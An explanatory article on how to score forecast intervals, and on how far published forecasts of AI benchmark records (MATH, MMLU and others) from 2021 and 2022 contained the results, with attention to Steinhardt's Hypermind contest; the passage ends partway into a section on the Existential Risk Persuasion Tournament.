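# How often AI benchmark results have fallen inside published forecast intervals

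## What is a forecast interval, and how is it scored?

A forecast interval is a range of values with a stated probability of containing some future result. Since about 2019, forecasters and researchers have published such ranges for the scores that AI systems would reach on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. MMLU, for example, is a large collection of academic questions, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Forecasters usually predict the state of the art, which is the best score that anyone has credibly reported for any AI system on the benchmark by a given date. The question of how reliable these ranges are arose with a set that paid forecasters produced in 2021. Since then, many more ranges have come from surveys and statistical models, and their forecast dates have passed.

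A forecast interval usually comes from a probability distribution over possible scores. The distribution's median is the value with half the probability on either side, and its 10th percentile is the value with a tenth of the probability at or below it. A central 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks next December's best score is as likely to be above 50 as below it, with a 10% chance of being below 40 and a 10% chance of being above 60. The forecaster's median is then 50, and the central 80% interval is 40 to 60. The 80% is called the nominal level. Statisticians write it as 1−α, where α is the probability outside the interval, here 0.2.

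### Scores at a date, and dates for a score

A forecast interval can cover either the score on a given date or the date when a given score is reached. Two papers from 2025 took one approach each to forecast the time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, from the evaluation organisation METR, gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for when the horizon would reach one month of work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many benchmarks on a single scale of capability, extrapolated to a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

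If progress is faster than forecast, a score lands above its interval, while a date lands before its interval starts. The two kinds of question also resolve, meaning they are officially settled under their written rules, at different times. A score question resolves soon after the day it names, but a date question stays open until a system reaches the target. METR's interval starts in mid-2028, so before then it can miss, if a system reaches the target early, but it cannot yet be correct. An early tally of date forecasts will therefore make them look less accurate than they are.

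### Why a prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval

METR's paper calls its range a "confidence interval", a common but slightly unfortunate usage. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) reserves that term for estimates of a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the slope of a trend, and uses "prediction interval" for a range meant to contain a future value.

The gap between them can be large. *Using confidence intervals when prediction intervals are needed*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, fits a straight line to some data and looks at one point along it. The 95% confidence interval for the average value there is 6.634 to 7.568. The 95% prediction interval for a single new value is 5.139 to 9.062, about four times as wide. The reason is that two variances add up:

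variance of the prediction error = scatter of individual values around the true line + uncertainty about where the line is

A confidence interval includes only the uncertainty about where the true line is. More data will shrink that uncertainty towards zero, but individual results will still scatter around the line.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same layers to predict language models' benchmark scores. Its procedure draws a plausible set of parameters for the fitted statistical model, then a plausible level of ability for the family of AI systems, then an actual score given both. It repeats this many times and takes the interval from the percentiles of the resulting scores. Without the last draw, the interval would be for the expected score, which is too narrow for the actual score.

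A confidence interval for an AI trend is easy to mistake for a forecast interval. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the best models gain 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, that is a gain of 1.35 to 2.01 units. This range describes how far the fitted line rises if it stays straight, but the best model of October 2028 could be some distance above or below the line.

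The trend itself could also change. The same paper reports that an extrapolation made in September 2024, a date chosen as a hard case because it fell just before the first reasoning models appeared, would have been slightly too low for the following year. The probable cause was those models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's date interval does not account for such changes. Its analysts perturbed their data 10,000 times, varying the tasks, the runs and the models, and recorded how far the extrapolated date moved. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, and that real forecasts would have larger errors.

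Chatfield wrote that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasters compute them as if the fitted model were true and the environment would not change. He considered error in the estimated parameters less important, except in samples of fewer than about 50 observations. Both of METR's samples were smaller than that, with 11 models in its full trend and seven in its faster 2024–2025 trend.

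### Coverage, and what it leaves out

The simplest check on a set of intervals is coverage, the share of them that contained the result. Coverage should be close to the nominal level, so about eighty of a hundred 80% intervals should contain their results. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) found poor coverage when they asked 11 AI models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles. Depending on the model, the intervals contained the correct answer between 61.5% and 79.1% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko call this overconfidence, meaning the intervals were too narrow for their stated level, but add that some models gave wide intervals and still missed often.

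Low coverage can have more than one cause. In an invented example, results follow a bell curve centered on 60, with 80% of them between 50 and 70. Three forecasters each give what they call 80% intervals.

- Ann always says 57 to 63. Her centre is right and her range is too narrow. Her intervals contain 30% of the results, and her misses fall equally above and below.
- Ben says 36 to 56. His width is right but his centre is 14 points too low. His intervals also contain 30% of the results, and practically all his misses are results above his range.
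- Cara says 43 to 49, which is both too narrow and too low. She catches about 6%.

Ann and Ben have the same coverage but need different corrections. Ann should widen her intervals, and Ben should move his up. If Ben only doubled the width of his intervals, he would reach 80% coverage, but his forecasts would still be 14 points too low. Ben's forecasts show bias, which is a tendency for results to fall on one side of the forecasts.

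The percentile of the result distinguishes these cases. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below what happened. If a forecaster is calibrated, a tenth of results should fall below her 10th percentiles, another tenth between her 10th and 20th, and so on. Over many forecasts, the percentiles of the results should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes how to read departures from evenness on a histogram. A U shape, with results crowding both ends, suggests distributions that are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope towards one side means bias.

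In the invented example, if we give each forecaster a bell curve that matches the stated interval, Ann's results form a U shape, with 35% below the 10th percentile of her forecasts and 35% above the 90th. Ben's form a slope, with 70% above the 90th percentile. Cara's results also cluster near the top, but they differ from Ben's in how high they fall. A typical result of 60 is at the 96th percentile of Ben's forecast, which makes it fairly surprising. It is beyond the 99.9999th percentile of Cara's, which means she had almost ruled it out.

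These checks need a fair number of outcomes, because with only a handful the result could be due to luck. Average coverage can also hide periods when the intervals perform badly. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, looked at 80% intervals from forecasting models for daily bike rentals and found that coverage varied with the seasons, dropping below 60% in some stretches. Yet they report that overall coverage was often close to the nominal level across several such data series. Similarly, a few quiet years of benchmark results well inside the intervals could hide a year of sudden jumps in the average.

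### Putting a price on width

Coverage is also easy to game. Benchmark scores mostly run from 0 to 100, so a forecaster who always answers "0 to 100" on those benchmarks never misses. A forecaster who wants exactly 80% coverage can give that answer on four questions out of five and a range that is sure to miss on the fifth. The resulting record looks perfect, but the intervals give no information about what the scores are likely to be.

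Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting in which one forecaster ignored all current information and issued the same distribution every time. Its 90% intervals contained 90.7% of the results, about the same as the ideal forecaster's 90.0%, but they were 4.65 units wide, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster. The results were also spread evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts, which shows that an even spread is necessary for an ideal forecast but not sufficient. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecast distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated.

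One way to do that is to report width next to coverage. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which fills gaps in a table of existing benchmark scores, gives for its 80% intervals both the share of hidden scores they contained and their median width in points. (Hidden scores of existing models are a gentler test than next year's record, since no change of trend can intervene.) The other way is to combine the two in a single number. For a central interval from L to U at level 1−α, the interval score is

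(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

with a distance of zero if the result falls inside. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) describes it as two penalties, one for width and one for failing to cover, so lower is better.

In an invented example, a forecaster gives an 80% interval of 40 to 60 and the result is 75. Here α is 0.2, so 2/α is 10. The interval is 20 points wide and the result lies 15 points outside it, so the score is 20 + 10×15 = 170. A rival's interval of 30 to 80 contains the result, so its score is just its width, 50, which is better because lower scores are better. If the result had been 55, the narrow interval would have scored better, with 20 against 50. The two tie at a result of 63, so the narrow interval still scores better if it misses by less than 3 points.

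The factor 2/α ensures that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper bound of an 80% interval by one point. This always adds one point to the score for width, and it removes ten points of penalty whenever the result lies above the new bound. The change improves the expected score if the chance of such a result is more than one in ten and worsens it if the chance is less, so the best upper bound is the forecaster's own 90th percentile. By the same argument, the best lower bound is the 10th percentile. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes such rules as giving forecasters no incentive to lie about what they believe.

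Greenberg, who was interested in training people, worried about scoring rules that let a few huge misses outweigh everything else. The interval score has some of this problem when questions differ in scale. Qin and Andriushchenko took logarithms of all the values before scoring, so that questions with answers in the millions would not outweigh the rest. This step is needed for a time horizon that grows exponentially, but hardly for percentage scores.

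The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the actual value, so lower is again better. Calculating it requires the whole distribution, not just two bounds. The penalty is very large when the forecaster had treated the result as almost impossible.

### Whose interval?

When several people forecast the same score, coverage depends on which interval one checks. Suppose three people give 80% intervals of 20 to 40, 45 to 65 and 70 to 90 (these numbers are also invented), and the result is 75. Only the third person's interval contains the result, so coverage across the individual intervals is 33%. One can also form an aggregate forecast, a single distribution for the group, by averaging the probabilities that the three people assign to each possible score. If each person's forecast is a bell curve, the aggregate's 80% interval runs from about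 26 to 84. This contains the result, so coverage is 100%. Another option is to take the median of the three lower bounds and the median of the three upper bounds, which gives an interval of 45 to 65. This does not contain the result, so coverage is 0%.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that the pool is wider because it includes the forecasters' disagreement about the centre, which averaging their percentiles leaves out. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean, but averaging percentiles always gives the narrower distribution. Taking the median of the bounds leaves out the disagreement in much the same way, though it is not quite the same as averaging them.

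Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. The same paper found that averaged percentiles beat the pool on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, even where the pool was already overconfident. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) reviewed 49 studies in which experts gave percentiles for unknown quantities. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the averaged percentiles were statistically accurate. These findings may be compatible, because a narrower forecast can earn a better overall score while containing fewer results than it should. Cooke's finding is the more worrying one for a question about coverage. A miss by an interval of median bounds is thus weaker evidence against the crowd than a miss by the pool, except where everyone errs in the same direction. If all three people had put their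 90th percentiles below 65, a result of 75 would have fallen outside every interval built from their answers in these ways.

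## Did the intervals commissioned in 2021 contain the results?

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts whose dates have now all passed. His research group put six questions to Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts, and he published the answers that August in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), on his blog, Bounded Regret. Two questions were about geopolitics. For each of the other four, forecasters predicted the state of the art on one benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

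The prizes totaled $30,000, or $5,000 a question, and rose from $3,000 for the 2022 dates to $12,000 for the 2025 dates. Platforms of this kind typically pay by a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people forecast each benchmark, and Hypermind combined their answers into a single forecast. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, which is probably too generous, since anyone could sign up.

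### The four benchmarks

MATH is a set of about 12,000 problems in the style of school mathematics contests. The system has to produce the answer itself, so guessing hardly helps. When the benchmark came out in early 2021, the best AI system scored 6.9%, while the computer science undergraduates its creators tested scored between 40% and 90%. The creators found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

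MMLU is a large collection of multiple-choice academic questions covering 57 subjects at high school, college and professional level. Random guessing earns about 25%. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 44% when the benchmark appeared, and the record had risen to about 50% by the time of the contest. The benchmark's creators estimated expert performance at 89.8%.

The other two benchmarks test vision. In Something Something v2, a system must recognise what is happening in short video clips. Adversarial CIFAR-10 uses small photographs of ten kinds of object, and an adversary alters the pixels slightly to mislead the system. The score is the share of altered pictures that the system still labels correctly, so it measures robustness more than raw ability.

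The rules for counting a result mattered later. Metaculus, another forecasting site, reproduces the MMLU rules on its question page *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. A score counted if a paper or a laboratory's official channel reported it by 30 June, even if the model was not public. Scores from models trained specifically on MMLU data did not count. The MATH rules were similar. They allowed any training that did not use the test problems, and Steinhardt decided unclear cases.

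### The first results, June 2022

Forecasters had about ten months between the contest and the first date. The results were as follows.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Difference in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |

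Coverage was therefore 50%, against a nominal level of 90%. With only four intervals, this is modest evidence of a problem. If the intervals were calibrated and the benchmarks were independent, two or more misses would still occur about 5% of the time. The benchmarks were also related, since scores on MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models. If those two forecasts always hit or missed together, a calibrated crowd would miss both 10% of the time. Three of the four results were above the median forecasts, but this is not unusual enough to prove much about bias at this stage.

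The size of the MATH miss is much stronger evidence. In the charts Steinhardt published of the crowd's distributions, the results for MATH and MMLU both lie in the far upper tail. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH. Even if 20% was only their 95th percentile, a result of 50.3% would be more than eight standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve centred on 12.7%. The real distribution may not have been a bell curve, but a miss this large is too unlikely under any plausible shape to be ordinary bad luck.

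The MMLU miss was smaller. The record passed the crowd's median in December 2021, when Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, scored 60.0%. In March 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla raised the record to 67.5%, which Metaculus still describes as "significantly outside" the forecasters' intervals.

The vision forecasts did better, but their intervals also seem to have been narrow. Steinhardt described both results as somewhat in the tails, though one was less than four points from its median and the other less than three. The intervals contained the results because the medians were nearly right. An error half as large as the one on MATH would have put either result outside its interval. Steinhardt was also uneasy about the direction of the robustness result, because it suggested that AI systems were gaining capability faster than safety.

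### The record that arrived on the last day

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers made Minerva by further training PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, keeping the formulas that ordinary data cleaning often strips out. The largest version of PaLM scored 8.8% on MATH before this training and 33.6% after it.

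Lewkowycz and colleagues then had the model attempt each problem 64 times and took its most common final answer. This majority vote raised the score to 50.3%. It helps because a problem usually has far more possible wrong answers than right ones, so correct attempts tend to agree more often than wrong ones.

These steps suggest that the forecasters underestimated how soon better methods would come and how much they would add. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and still scored below the crowd's median of 12.7%, so a forecaster who expected only larger models would have been about right. The benchmark's creators were also right when they wrote that size would not be enough. The smallest version of Minerva, about a sixtieth of the size of the largest, scored 14.1% with a single attempt at each problem, already above the median.

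Google released the paper on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, which Steinhardt understood to be a coincidence. The day before, the published record was still 6.9%, from the paper that introduced MATH. If the question had resolved then, the official result would have been 5.8 points below the median instead of 37.6 points above it, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic about mathematics. If the crowd's interval reached about as far below the median as above it, 6.9% would have been inside, near the bottom, and three of the four intervals would have contained their results.

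The formal verdict on this question therefore depends on a single day, but the broader verdict on the MATH forecasts does not. If Minerva had come too late for this question, it would have counted towards the next date, June 2023, and its 50.3% was far above the same crowd's median of about 21% for that date. Majority voting does not change the verdict either, since Minerva's score without it, 33.6%, was also well above what the forecasters had considered likely.

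The 6.9% record was also out of date as a measure of what AI systems could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave the same test to davinci-002, OpenAI's latest publicly available model, and it scored 19.1%. Anyone with access to that model could have run the test and published the score before the deadline. Even without Minerva, the result would then have been near the top of the crowd's range. A forecast of the state of the art is partly a forecast of what people will test and publish. On a new benchmark that few teams have tried, the published record can stay the same for a year while AI systems improve, then rise sharply when someone tests a newer system.

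### The later dates

Later years should be harder to forecast, so forecasters usually make their intervals for those years wider. Here we compare the medians from 2021 with the best score known to have been reached by each date.

| Date | Median forecast for MATH, made in 2021 | State of the art |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | about 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | about 31% | at least 69.6% |
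| June 2025 | about 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% | at least 94.8% |

The figure for 2023 comes from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) and is the score of an OpenAI system based on GPT-4 and trained to write its solutions step by step. The last figure, 94.8%, comes from a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, in which Barnett (2021) asked for the record by the start of 2025. In 2025 the best systems reached at least 97.3% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 of the problems.

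A benchmark record cannot fall, so some of these forecasts failed long before their dates. A system scored 69.6% in 2023, which ruled out the 2025 range of 40% to 60% two years early. For the same reason, the 2024 forecast missed regardless of the exact record in June 2024, which was at least 38 points above the forecast median.

Metaculus opened parallel questions with the same rules and dates, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). Both closed to forecasts on 29 June 2025 and were still unresolved that autumn. The delay doesn't change the conclusion for MATH, since any answer Metaculus could reasonably give is far above the 2021 range.

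The rules, if anything, lowered the official scores, so a looser reading would have made the misses larger. OpenAI's 2023 paper described a method for choosing among a model's solutions that scored about ten points higher than majority vote, but Steinhardt did not count it because its training used problems that the rules set aside. Shortly after the June 2023 date, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, but whether models were allowed calculators was disputed. In the discussion below *AI forecasting two years in*, one commenter replied that the questions assumed no calculator, as do the contests that the problems come from, and that a comment on Metaculus had specified this in early 2022, some months after the Hypermind crowd made its forecasts.

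The crowd underestimated progress on MATH at least twice, but its four misses there should not be counted as four separate failures. Minerva's score in June 2022 was already above the medians for 2023 and 2024, so one early jump accounts for most of the first three misses. Minerva's 50.3% was also almost exactly the crowd's median for 2025, and that forecast would have been excellent if progress had then stopped. The 2025 result fell outside the range because of a second large advance, from solving about half of the problems to solving nearly all of them.

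On MMLU, GPT-4 set the record for June 2023 at 86.4%, only a few points below the estimate for human experts. The 2021 forecasters' median for 2022 was 57.1%, so a median of 86.4% for 2023 would have meant expecting a gain of nearly 30 points in one year. That is very unlikely, given that Hypermind's revised median for June 2023 was only 72.5%, even though the 67.5% result was already known when it was made. It is less certain whether the original intervals for 2024 and 2025 included 86.4%, but the record on those dates was at least that high.

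Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU, which he considered the most notable of the four benchmarks. The forecasts for these two had also been the least accurate in the first year. The contest's long-range record therefore covers only language models, in a period when they improved unusually fast, and would probably look less bad if it included the vision benchmarks.

### Was the contest at fault?

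In a 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt considered several ways in which the contest itself might have produced poor forecasts. One was that the prizes were small. He calculated that the average participant stood to win about $80 per benchmark over the four years, or $20 per date. If the six questions for the first date shared the $3,000 for 2022 equally, each had a pool of $500, or around $8 a person, which is too little to motivate much research. But the prizes for 2025 were four times as large, and the crowd's 2021 forecast for that year missed by even more.

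Eli Lifland, one of the participants, pointed out that the fixed pool also gave forecasters a reason to keep their arguments to themselves, because they were competing for shares of the same money. He saw very little discussion on the question pages. Forecasters who don't share their reasoning have fewer chances to notice something they have all overlooked.

A more serious complaint is that Hypermind's software limited how spread out a forecaster's distribution could be, and the limit varied from question to question. Lifland wrote in 2021, before any results were known, that he wanted to make all of his forecasts substantially wider and that the limits made the crowd's forecasts much too narrow "for no real reason". Steinhardt also warned that the 2025 range for MATH might be artificially narrow. Some of the intervals therefore didn't quite match what the forecasters believed, and a low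 coverage figure partly reflects those limits.

The limit may have kept the MMLU result outside the forecast intervals. A bell curve centred on 57.1% would have its 95th percentile at 67.5% with a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, and Lifland complained in his notes at the time about how low the maximum was. But he later gave only a 40% chance that a higher limit would have brought the result inside his own 90% interval. He thought the same might be true of the crowd's interval.

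Hypermind's limit on spread is a poor explanation for the miss on MATH, because Lifland had not used all the spread it allowed him. He would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves into one forecast, as Metaculus permits, but he was 90% confident that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. With a median of 12.7%, a bell curve would need a standard deviation of about 23 points to put its 95th percentile at 50.3%, and it would then give nearly 30% of its probability to scores below zero. The forecast needed a long tail toward high scores, and a forecaster would have had to think of a reason to include one.

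Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* (2022) reports that on Metaculus, where the controls were more flexible, an unusually large share of results on numerical questions still landed where he had put very little probability, so his tails were too short there too. This is one person's record, and it covers many subjects besides AI, but it suggests that better software would not have fixed the problem.

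None of these complaints apply to another forecast Steinhardt bought. He paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its track record and interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the state of the art on MATH in 2026. The group used a tool that accepts distributions of any shape. Its forecast put 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022, at around the 75th percentile, which means the group saw only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher than that by 2026.

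That comparison is indirect, because the group did not forecast 2022. The 2022 score was at the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, so the group must have thought that score a good deal less likely for 2022. By January 2025 the record was 94.8%, much further up the same distribution. Samotsvety's forecast is also not fully independent of the other evidence, since Lifland belonged to the group. Still, the forecast makes it hard to attribute the miss on MATH to either the pay or the software.

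### Would better forecasters have known?

The problem may have been the forecasters. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* suspected that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI than forecasters elsewhere. He also recalled that the site displayed the current score next to the question, which he thought would pull poorly informed forecasters towards that score. The MATH score was then 6.9%, so a forecast like 12.7% may have seemed bold.

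Lifland's forecasts suggest that skill was not enough to predict the results accurately. He ranked first on one forecasting site and ninth on another, yet he predicted slower progress than the Hypermind crowd on every question about the speed of AI progress. He also criticised Steinhardt for deferring too much to the crowd. He finished 70th of 146 in the contest's first year, slightly better than average despite two bad misses, so most of the others must have missed badly too. The crowd's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low, but closer than his.

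AI specialists might not have done better either. Steinhardt wrote in August 2021 that the median of 52% for 2025 was "a big update for me", and that he was not sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. He also thought he expected faster progress than most researchers in his field. If he was right, the typical researcher would have been further off than the Hypermind crowd. But nobody had collected such forecasts from researchers in advance, so this comparison rests on his impression of his colleagues and his conversations with them.

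The history of other benchmarks might have improved the forecasts. After the results, the AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, a test in which a system predicts the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release, which is very close to what happened on MATH. Lifland cited SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which AI systems passed the human score in about a year and a half. He concluded that he had paid too little attention to how fast scores tend to rise on new language benchmarks and had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to the field.

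Evans argued that when few people have tried a benchmark and scores are very low, the range of possible results should be wide. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH by June 2022 a probability of more than 5%, though he admitted he was saying this with hindsight. The examples also depend on hindsight, because people remember the benchmarks where scores rose quickly, and Lifland knew of no thorough study of how often that happens. But even without foreseeing Minerva, a forecaster in 2021 could have known that only a handful of systems had ever attempted MATH, which was reason enough for a much longer upper tail than the crowd's forecast had.

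## Did forecasts made in 2022 do better?

Most forecasts made just after the surprise of June 2022 were much better, at least for the following year. Three sets of forecasts cover 30 June 2023. Steinhardt registered his on 17 July 2022 and explained his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Metaculus had a crowd forecast on the same day, and Hypermind ran a second round that closed on 14 August. By then the results of the first round were public, including Minerva's 50.3% on MATH.

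| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind median, mid-July | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt's central 80% interval for MATH ran from 55% to 90%, and the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. His central 50% interval for MMLU ran from 77% to 89%, and the result fell at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd expected slightly more progress than he did. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he judged the crowd's forecasts a little better than his own because his error on MMLU was larger than his error on MATH.

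Hypermind's range for MATH also contained the result and was narrower than Steinhardt's, so he thought Hypermind had done better on that question. But the MMLU result was about 14 points above Hypermind's July median and far outside its final distribution, for the second year in a row.

The second MMLU miss is harder to excuse than the first. Steinhardt had written in July that Hypermind's median for the following summer, 72.5%, looked too low because existing methods could already beat it if combined. Chinchilla held the MMLU record, but Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on them, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A system that matched the better of the two on every subject would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%. By October a Google model called Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2%, which put the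 record above the median with eight months to go.

Some of Hypermind's forecasts may have been out of date. One participant asked Steinhardt whether the figures for 2023 included forecasts from 2021 that people had never updated, which would have pulled the crowd's median down. The same participant had not forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did and didn't think it right to use it. People with the best information about an unreleased model often have a duty to keep it confidential, so public forecasts will tend to exclude some of the best-informed people.

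### How Steinhardt arrived at his numbers

Steinhardt's forecasts came from a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH, they started with the record, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out. At that rate, it would have reached 85.1% by June 2023. But on other benchmarks, large early gains had usually been followed by slower ones, so Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier speed, which gave 71%.

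The group then listed possible improvements and estimated how many points each might add. If a large organisation made a serious attempt, Steinhardt expected a gain of 21 points, with a one-in-four chance of less than 14 and a one-in-five chance of more than 28. The middle estimate was again 71%.

The lower end of his range came mainly from the possibility of a year with no new leading language model and no major paper on mathematics. He counted six leading models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He put the chance of a year without a major mathematics paper at 33%. Multiplying these gives 6%, but he raised the result to 12%, partly because the two events were probably correlated and partly because the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

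These arguments gave him a median of 71%. He raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, so the two forecasts are not quite independent.

For MMLU he relied more on the trend, because more teams had already worked on the benchmark and progress had been steadier. He estimated that scores had been rising by 1.2 points a month and assumed that this rate would fall by a quarter, which meant a gain of 10.8 points over the year. Adding this to the 74.2% that existing methods could reach together gave 85%. His estimate from a list of likely improvements was only 79.2%. He settled on 83%, then subtracted a point for the chance that no new leading model would appear.

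This method is simple, but it gives a reason for both ends of the range, whereas the Hypermind crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH had no reason for its upper end.

### What produced the gains

Both records came from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. For MATH, OpenAI's researchers trained it further on 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text. They also had a model write solutions to practice problems and trained on the ones that reached the right answer. They meant this last step only to teach the model to write its solutions one step per line. Steinhardt suspected that it also improved the model's performance, because a similar technique had raised scores on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, from 74% to 82%.

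He later broke down the gain on MATH, which he put at 18 points. His breakdown is a guess, but it can be compared with the list he had made a year earlier.

| Source of gain on MATH | Points he expected in 2022 | His estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better way of choosing among answers than majority vote | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training data | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
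| Better balance between model size and data | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

The improvement Steinhardt had thought most promising added nothing to the official score, because the contest's rules excluded OpenAI's new method of choosing among answers. He had also forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new model can be worse than its predecessor in some respects. Minerva had trained on 26 billion tokens of mathematical and technical text, far more than the new system had.

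His forecast was therefore accurate partly because these errors cancelled out. This is a good argument for wide intervals, since even a forecaster with a sensible list of causes could not tell which would matter.

GPT-4 set the MMLU record without special training for the test, using ordinary prompts with five worked examples. Steinhardt had predicted that the gains would come from general improvements in language models, mainly scale, though he slightly underestimated how much scale would add. Several other methods on his list were publicly available and would probably have raised the score further, but nobody had published an MMLU result using them.

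### How much do two good forecasts prove?

Steinhardt made the forecasts and also judged unclear cases on MATH, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy". It made little difference here, because if he had accepted OpenAI's ineligible method, the MATH result would have been around 80%, at about the 70th percentile of his forecast instead of the 41st.

The small number of results is a bigger limitation. If two results are independent, a calibrated forecaster will see both land in the middle half of the forecasts one time in four. A forecaster whose bell curves are half as wide as they should be will see this about one time in fourteen. Steinhardt's results are therefore only modest evidence of good calibration. They were also not really independent, because both came from GPT-4. If OpenAI had released it four months later, both results would probably have been lower.

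Some later accounts draw stronger conclusions from this episode than the evidence supports. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Steinhardt for the conclusion that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters had not. But no one had scored the forecasts of any one group of researchers in both years. The evidence for the first year was mostly what Steinhardt had heard in hallway conversations, and the evidence for the second was his own two forecasts and a tournament whose questions had not yet resolved. He acknowledged that experts who choose to register forecasts are probably better forecasters than those who don't, and that people may think harder when they have to write down a number.

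In July 2022 the Metaculus medians for MATH were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. For MMLU they were 88% and 93% for the same dates. The MATH record had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, so the Metaculus median for June 2025 was at least 6.8 points too low. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters had given a MATH median for June 2025 that was more than 40 points too low. Knowing about Minerva removed most of that error from the 2022 forecast.

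### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Another set of AI forecasts from 2022 comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October of that year. The tournament was mainly about threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, it had 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields. The superforecasters were generalists who had done well in earlier tournaments, mainly on short-range questions about politics and economics.

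The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, so they designed the tournament around discussion. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. The tournament had four stages in all, and each team wrote up the main arguments on both sides.

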